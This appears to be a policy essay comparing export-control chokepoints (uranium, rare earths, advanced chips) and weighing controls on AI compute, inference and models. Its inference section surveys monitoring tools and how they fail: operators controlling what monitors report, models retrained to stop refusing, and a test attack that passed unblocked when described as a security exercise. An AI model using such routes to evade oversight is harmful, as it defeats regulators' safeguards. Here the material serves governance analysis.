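Inspectors check a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

Unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A large discrepancy suggests either poor measurement or theft. The method can't find a plant that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden most of its bomb programme. Since 1997, states have been able to accept wider inspections, in which inspectors can visit undeclared sites and test dust for traces of enriched uranium.

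The worst failure of these controls began with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. In 1975 he took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers home to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought parts from European companies and assembled the centrifuges itself. Many of the parts weren't on any control list. Within about ten years, Pakistan could probably make weapons-grade uranium. Khan's network, which had a trading hub in Dubai and a workshop in Malaysia, later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It lasted until 2003, when Western governments seized a shipment of parts bound for Libya.

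The controls still caused long delays. Libya had money, designs and crates of components, but never got a working enrichment plant. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. Export controls are only part of the reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead or decided they were safer without one. But a country that wanted a bomb usually had to spend a decade or more buying equipment, which gave others time to notice and put pressure on it.

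### Rare earths, in 2010 and 2025

The most-used rare earths are as common as copper or lead, according to Boston University's *Rare Earth Frontiers*, a summary of a book by the geographer Julie Klinger. They are hard to separate, though, because they are chemically so alike that a refinery may need hundreds of steps, many of which produce toxic waste. China accepted the pollution and undercut its competitors, and by 2010 it mined about 97% of the world's supply.

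In the summer of 2010, China cut its export quotas for rare earths by about 40%. Shipments to Japan stopped that September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships in disputed waters. China denied ordering an embargo, and scholars still disagree about how complete the stoppage was. Prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold by mid-2011.

Rare earth prices then collapsed. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, chose the episode because it looked like a best case for a sanction, with one dominant seller and buyers who badly needed the goods. They found that adjustments by buyers and sellers had kept the cost to Japan low. Gholz had described several of these adjustments in 2014. Chinese exporters smuggled material out or sold it as simple alloys that the quotas didn't cover. Magnet makers used less of the most expensive elements,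 and some oil refiners did without rare earths. New supply came from mines in Australia and California, with help from Japanese loans to the Australian company Lynas.

*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, by Laura Alfaro, Harald Fadinger and colleagues, presents evidence that China's restrictions led foreign manufacturers to innovate. It argues that this response can be strong enough to help the industries a restriction was meant to hurt. China ended its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

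By then cheap Chinese supply had returned, and many buyers had gone back to it. Molycorp, the company behind the California mine, went bankrupt that year. China's share of mining fell to roughly 60%, according to CITP, a British centre for research on trade policy. But China makes over nine-tenths of the strongest magnets and does about nine-tenths of the world's refining, so a carmaker can still depend on China for rare earths mined elsewhere.

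When President Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The seven included dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. Officials issued licences slowly and asked applicants for details of their products and customers. Within weeks several carmakers ran short, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week. China used its control of rare earths to loosen American controls on chip technology. In June the two governments reached a truce that restored some magnet exports, and the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China were part of the same bargain.

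In October 2025 Beijing announced much wider rules, under which a foreign-made product would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. The rules resembled the foreign direct product rule that the United States uses for chips. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it.

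HumanProgress, a project that promotes free markets, predicted in 2025 that China's leverage would fade as it had after 2010. Governments are spending more this time. Semafor's *US looks to Australia, DR Congo for minerals amid China restrictions* (2026) reports that the United States and Australia agreed to invest $1 billion each in mining projects. The US Defense Department has also bought a stake in MP Materials, which now owns the California mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. With its next plant, due in 2028, MP Materials should be able to make about 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, while China makes over 200,000.

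Prices also suggest that substitution is slower than in 2010. The Oregon Group, an investment research firm, reports that yttrium oxide, one of the materials under licence, costs 125 times as much in Europe as in China. Such a firm has a reason to promote mining to investors, and yttrium is an extreme case. But so large a gap could hardly last if buyers could use another refinery or smuggling were easy.

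### Watching and denying

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers the best-known explanation of how states get this kind of power. Companies build global networks to save money, and these networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers join where everyone else already is. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could see every inmate. It can also deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

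Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American pressure and European law, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks. The United States has also conducted surveillance on a huge scale over the internet, but it has rarely denied access, partly because it had no legal means of making its internet companies shut foreigners out. A state therefore needs both authority over a hub and the laws and agencies to use it.

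*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. China's restrictions on magnet exports in 2025 fit this definition well, because China let exports resume once it had received something in return.

Farrell and Newman also argue that using a hub as a weapon encourages others to leave it. A state stays in a network as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and each cut-off makes the next one look more likely. They cite the 2018 American decision to bar the Chinese company ZTE from buying American parts, which led Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. The first controls on AI chips came four years later. Farrell and Newman expected the greatest damage to come from allies, because European states already control some hubs and could build others.

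The cases mostly support them, with two complications. The first is that a state can drive others away from its chokepoint without ever using it. Germany started building radio stations years before Britain cut a cable, because it feared that Britain would. Tworek shows that the fear was partly mistaken, because the British Admiralty cancelled its contract with the Marconi company while German officials were worrying about a British radio network run by Marconi. The second complication is that buyers who leave may return. Many buyers of rare earths left Chinese suppliers after 2010 but came back when prices fell. Nvidia's case for selling chips to China relies on buyers behaving this way, but Beijing wants its own chips whatever foreign ones cost.

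The theory also fits chips imperfectly. Farrell and Newman tested it on finance and the internet, and they accept that it doesn't apply to goods such as oil that have many sellers. Leaving SWIFT is hard because thousands of banks would have to move together. China can stop using Nvidia's chips without anyone else's agreement, but it has to learn to make them itself. That is mainly an engineering problem, which can be solved with money and time, though possibly a long time.

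Denying a rival access can also end the chance to monitor it. Britain avoided this problem in 1914 because Germany's messages to America still had to cross British cables. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia leaves contracts and usage records with an operator whom American officials can question. If the new rule on overseas data centers leads that developer to use Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia instead, the United States will know less about the developer's work and may have to rely on satellite photographs.

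### What made control last

| Input | Time to find a substitute | Support from other states | Ability to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph cables | Over ten years, and still incomplete in 1918 | Strong in the empire, but neutral states carried German messages | High, since Britain could read the traffic |
| Uranium ore | About four years | Belgium, Brazil and the Netherlands | None in the Soviet bloc |
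| Enrichment equipment | About ten years for Pakistan, with stolen designs | Broad, and it included the Soviet Union | Good at declared sites, weaker elsewhere |
| Rare-earth ore, 2010 | One to three years for most uses | None | Low, with much smuggling |
| Rare-earth processing and magnets, 2025 | Probably five years or more | None | Moderate, through licence applications |

Substitution was fastest for raw materials, because anyone can look for ore and high prices give people a reason to. It was slowest for inputs such as centrifuges and magnets, which depended on practical skill and on machines that few companies made, as advanced chips do. The designs Khan stole saved Pakistan years of research, but it still had to buy thousands of precise parts. Chinese chipmakers face a similar problem without ASML's machines.

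China needed allied support less than the others did because every step from mining rare earths to making magnets took place within its borders. The United States can't copy that because its control of chips depends on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies, so the suppliers' agreement on enrichment is a closer model. That agreement held partly because its members all feared the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, for instance, wanted no more nuclear powers on its borders. Exporters who refused a sale also knew that their competitors had promised to refuse it. Allied governments are less united about Chinese AI, and their companies give up large sales to restrain it.

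Inspection allowed controls on uranium to last for decades. It also gave countries a reason to accept them, because those that opened their plants to inspectors could keep civilian nuclear power and reassure their neighbours. American chip controls offer China no comparable bargain. They are closer to Groves's attempt to corner the supply of uranium ore, although the chips are much harder to find elsewhere than ore was.

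Chips would be easier to inspect than uranium in one way, since they come from a handful of factories and each can carry a serial number. Inspectors could use the same stock-taking formula for them. But enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab years later, while a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has recommended videos. Inspectors would therefore have to find out how the chips had been used as well as count them.

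## Controls above the chip

Counting chips doesn't show how they are used, but governments could put legal duties on the companies that usually know. A cloud company knows who rents its machines and for how long, and a company that sells access to a model can read what its customers ask. Governments could also require chips to report their location, or license exports of models as they license exports of chips. Several of these measures work only while chips are hard to buy, so they can't replace controls on chips.

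### Know your customer

Banks have to identify the people who open accounts, find out who owns any company that opens one, and report suspicious payments. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government impose similar "know your customer" duties on cloud companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI. According to *Beyond Training*, the September 2026 survey by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, Egan and Heim treated cloud access as a chokepoint like those that money-laundering law uses in finance. Heim and other colleagues later described four roles for cloud companies: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

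The scheme suits large training jobs. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, or 70 million chip-hours. A cloud company that signs a contract that large will already have checked that the customer can pay, so asking who owns the customer adds little work. Its record of chip-hours would also let a regulator check the developer's own figure for training compute, which no government can now do independently. If the developer broke the rules, the cloud company could cut it off mid-run. A developer could hide the job's size by splitting it between several cloud companies, so the records would have to go to one regulator who could add them up.

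The US Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on the H200 already requires a company that wants to sell the chip to China to certify that the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. The seller must also list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are located there. The rule's weak point is that Chinese data centers do the screening for the US government and have little reason to be strict. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers puts a similar burden on operators in other countries, who at least risk losing future chip deliveries if they are lax.

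Inference is much harder to police this way. Ansari reports that Anthropic's fourth customer tier allows each customer 4,000 requests a minute, or nearly 5.8 million a day, and that a customer reaches OpenAI's first paid tier by spending $5. No company can investigate the ownership of everyone who spends $5. A suspicious customer doesn't have to look large, either. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June, 25,000 accounts made nearly 29 million exchanges, or about 1,160 each, which is modest use for a small business. Banks face the same problem with criminals who split a large sum into many small deposits, but a bank can at least add up the deposits, whereas the harm in a request depends on its content.

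### Twenty tools for regulating inference

Ansari studied which tools a government could use on a running model. He chose twenty and rated how ready each one was. Six monitor what the model is doing, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven restrict the model or its users. He based the ratings on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by May 22, 2026, and on a briefer review of Amazon's.

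Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that at least one of these companies already sells or uses. Two more could be ready in two to three years, two need five to ten years of research, and the last, measuring the electricity each request uses, is speculative.

He also asked whom each tool would work against, a question the readiness ratings leave open. For this he considered four kinds of adversary (the developer, the operator who runs the model, the customer, and someone who retrains it) at three levels of skill and resources. The results for customers and operators are:

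| Adversary | Tools adequate at low capability | At medium capability | At high capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Operator | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Seventeen tools are inadequate and three are partly effective against a highly capable operator, which here means a state that runs its own service. Almost all of them run on the operator's own computers, so the operator controls what they report.

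Rate limits are the simplest of the twenty. The company caps how many requests or tokens each customer can send per minute. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, or about 43 million a day. A successful attack in the Firefox test probably took about 2.2 billion tokens. If every token counted towards the limit, a customer on the lowest tier would need 51 days to use that many, or about a day with fifty accounts. A customer with the highest published limit, 10 million a minute, would need less than four hours. Rate limits slow down people who can't get many accounts, and they help most when the company also checks identities.

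Output filters are programs that check a model's answer before the customer sees it and block it if it breaks a rule. All four companies have them, but they differ. Amazon sells a filter that customers can adjust, Anthropic runs its own on its servers, and OpenAI offers developers a free, optional checking service. A law that required "filtering" without defining it would therefore mean something different at each company. A filter on the company's server still works if somebody has retrained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, but a person who runs an open model at home can leave the filter out.

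Attestation is the most promising of the three for agreements between states. It uses a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed area of a processor. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the program and the model's weights as they load, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key it holds. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved model. The inspector learns which model ran without seeing the weights or anyone's questions. Nvidia's H100 and B200 support attestation, but none of the four companies offers it to customers who use its models over the internet.

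A state might still extract the keys or compromise the company that issues them, so Ansari rates attestation as only partly effective against a state. It would be simpler for the state to run the forbidden model on other machines. Attestation can prove what happened only on the chips that take part, so inspectors still need a count of all the chips to rule out others.

### How far to trust the ratings

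The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty tools, picked at random, and gave the same rating for five and a rating one step more pessimistic for the other two. The usual statistic for agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect, is 0.74 if small disagreements count less than large ones and 0.53 if all disagreements count equally. Ansari warns against reading much into either number because the sample is so small.

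"Deployable" is also a generous label. It means that a company sells the underlying technology, but a regulator may need much more. Reports on a model's dangerous abilities count as a deployable tool, for instance, although the developer usually writes them. Ansari rates them adequate against a state-level adversary who secretly retrains a model, but marks the rating for reconsideration because such an adversary could test a different model or leave out bad results. A government that builds rules on commercial products also depends on companies continuing to offer them, and some may not. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation platform, part of the evidence for the reporting tool, on November 30, 2026.

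The zero for states that run their own service is more reliable than the fifteen. A different rater would probably also arrive at zero, because that figure depends on who controls the computers and hardly at all on fine judgements about readiness.

### The privacy cost

Monitoring inference may show a regulator what a patient asked about an illness or what a journalist asked about a minister, whereas monitoring training shows it a company's project. Ansari thinks inference monitoring is legally closer to tapping communications than to financial reporting, and notes that nobody has settled how much of it European or American privacy law allows.

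Companies already keep many of these records. OpenAI normally stores them for 30 days to look for abuse, though some customers can opt out. Google keeps the prompts and answers of certain advanced models for 60 days. These include Anthropic's Mythos and Fable when customers use them through Google's cloud, regardless of Anthropic's own policy. A government would therefore mostly be asking for access to existing records rather than for new surveillance. That makes monitoring cheaper, but also more worrying to anyone who distrusts the government. After 2000, the National Security Agency got much of its access to foreign communications from companies that already held the data.

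A milder option is to have companies record only how many tokens each customer uses. This reveals far less about people, but it can't distinguish a cyberattack from a large translation job. Even the full text may not be enough to identify an attack. In the Firefox test, the hosts blocked nothing when the team described its attack as a security exercise. Recording full text would therefore certainly reduce privacy, with a doubtful gain in security for most models. Full records seem easier to justify for the few models with unusually dangerous abilities, and Google does roughly this. Monitoring everything would also give people with secrets, innocent or not, a reason to move to open models on their own machines.

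Regulating inference has one political advantage, which is that most countries can set rules for services their citizens use, even though they have too few chips to influence how anyone trains a leading model. But a single request may involve a customer, a service provider, a data center and a chip designer in four different countries, each of which may have its own rules.

Three of the twenty tools depend directly on controls built into hardware, and two of those require knowing where a chip is. A company's logs record which region it sent a request to, but they don't prove which building processed it.

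### Chips that report where they are

Location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took:

Maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × speed of the signal

In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Even over a radio link at the speed of light, it could be no more than 750 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer.

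Estimates differ on how precisely delay-based checks can locate a chip. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports requiring such checks by law, says they can place a chip within about 50 miles and need only a software update. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expected them to identify the country, which is enough to catch most smuggling to China. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, says developers have demonstrated these checks on Nvidia's H100s.

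A correct reply proves that a certain key is near a certain server. If someone copied the key out of a chip, another device could answer in its place. The reply also contains no information about the user or the work, so a chip in Johor that a Chinese company rents would pass every test. A smuggler can also keep a chip from answering, though missing replies would still help an investigator, who could ask the Malaysian buyer to produce the missing chips. BIS now mostly has to trace chips through long chains of companies, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls almost impossible with the agency's resources.

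### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a requirement of this kind since May 2025. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, at first told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping them from starting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, is milder. The Center for AI Safety quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a "kill switch" or a mechanism that confines a chip to one area. A smuggled chip that reported its location as Shenzhen would keep working, and BIS would have to pursue whoever had sold it.

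A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose signals from the chip or settle for periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that owners could move anything incriminating off-site before a regular inspection. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, lists written assurances from companies as another option. The weakest version of the law would therefore add little to what BIS can already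 ask for.

The industry's main objection has been technical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's own staff had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a related product that Nvidia already sells, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. The industry may therefore have a stronger case on the effect on sales than on feasibility.

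In mid-November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers might add to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December.

Chinese officials object to location tracking as a security threat. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, it cited American lawmakers' demands for such tracking. The Center for AI Safety responds that a backdoor is hidden access, while the purpose of this software would be disclosed and the chip's owner would control it. A Chinese buyer might reasonably answer that an American company writes the software and can update it. The dispute would matter a great deal if Nvidia sold chips to China in quantity, or if the two governments wanted to use tracking to verify an agreement. It matters less for smuggling, because a Chinese ban on chips that report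 their location would help the United States keep those chips out of China.

### China's draft controls on models and agents

China has started to control exports from the upper layers of the AI stack. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that 23 of them are in AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since October 16, and the public could comment on the proposal until November 15.

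China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They would also ban exports of software that writes and mutates malicious code by itself. Most of the other AI technologies would need an export licence.

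The tests for a restricted model are in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. A model needs a licence if it meets any one of these:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

The first test uses the same compute threshold as the American states. The other two cover models that a compute threshold misses, which matters in China, where developers have built strong models with much less compute. A top-ten test also stays current because the list changes as models improve. But like the EU's test of "high-impact capabilities", it can stop covering a model that is still dangerous.

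The draft even covers the abilities that scaffolding gives an agent. According to 荣, it restricts an agent's planning technology if that technology can break a task into 20 or more steps with at least 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of them. Other tests apply to technology that coordinates 60 agents at once or chooses correctly among 200 outside tools. Exporters may find these tests hard to apply, since the scores depend heavily on which tasks the tester picks.

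The ministries define an export narrowly. A company needs permission to sell a restricted technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad, or install an unpublished model on a foreign customer's machines. It does not need permission to serve foreigners over the internet, whether through an app, a website or a direct connection to the model. In July officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne, but the draft does not restrict access over the internet. Washington's approach to chips has moved in the opposite direction, from controlling shipments towards controlling remote use.

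An attempted acquisition seems to have prompted much of this. Manus, which developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for over $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned the deal in August. The new list would let officials stop such a transfer earlier, when the technology leaves the country.

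### The exemption for open models

The proposed controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Among 荣's examples, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the published version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are over the two-trillion-parameter limit but exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters. Its top-ten ranking would otherwise bring it under the controls, but it is also exempt because DeepSeek has published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the limit too, and would need a licence because its weights are private.

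The American control on model weights, which BIS never enforced, exempted public weights in the same way. The two differ on future releases. The American rule did not require developers to get a licence before publishing. Under the Chinese draft, a company that wants to open-source a restricted technology gets an automatic licence almost as soon as it reports the export, as the commerce ministry explained in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The ministry presents this as support for open-source AI, and for now it is, but it also means that the government would learn of an important release before the weights were public.

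The ministry can change the list later. In its published answers to reporters, it promised to remove technologies as they fall behind, and nothing would prevent it from tightening the terms for others. Beijing has reason not to tighten them, because free models have won Chinese companies many users abroad. But an incident involving a Chinese open model could quickly lead it to reconsider.

### Who holds each point of control

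| Measure | Who controls it | Information it gives | Does it reach open weights on private hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer checks | Cloud companies, and the governments that regulate them | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | No |
| Monitoring and limits on inference | Companies that run models | Requests, answers and volume of use | No |
| Location verification | Chip makers and the US Commerce Department | Where a chip is | Partly, since it locates the chip but not the model |
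| China's draft export controls | The Chinese government | Transfers of advanced models and agents, and notice of open releases | Only before release |

Cloud checks depend on chip controls, because a customer who wants to avoid the checks will buy chips instead of renting them, if anyone will sell. While chips are scarce and sellers need licences, a Chinese developer has to deal with a cloud company that American officials can pressure. If Huawei could supply enough good chips, that developer would have no reason to comply with American checks. Location checks also depend on chip controls, since Huawei has no reason to build them into its chips for the American government.

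Limits on inference depend less on chips than on whether a company's closed model is clearly better than open ones. Someone who can get the same help from an open model on a rented server can ignore the company's filters and limits. Open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so a filter on a new ability gives defenders about that much time.

A small group that owns one server with eight H100s escapes nearly all of these controls. It doesn't rent computing power or send queries to an outside provider, and its chips' location reports may accurately show a country where the chips are legal. The last chance to stop such a group from using a dangerous model is before someone publishes the weights. The Chinese government may soon have a formal role in that decision for many of the strongest open models, though it has so far chosen to approve them automatically.
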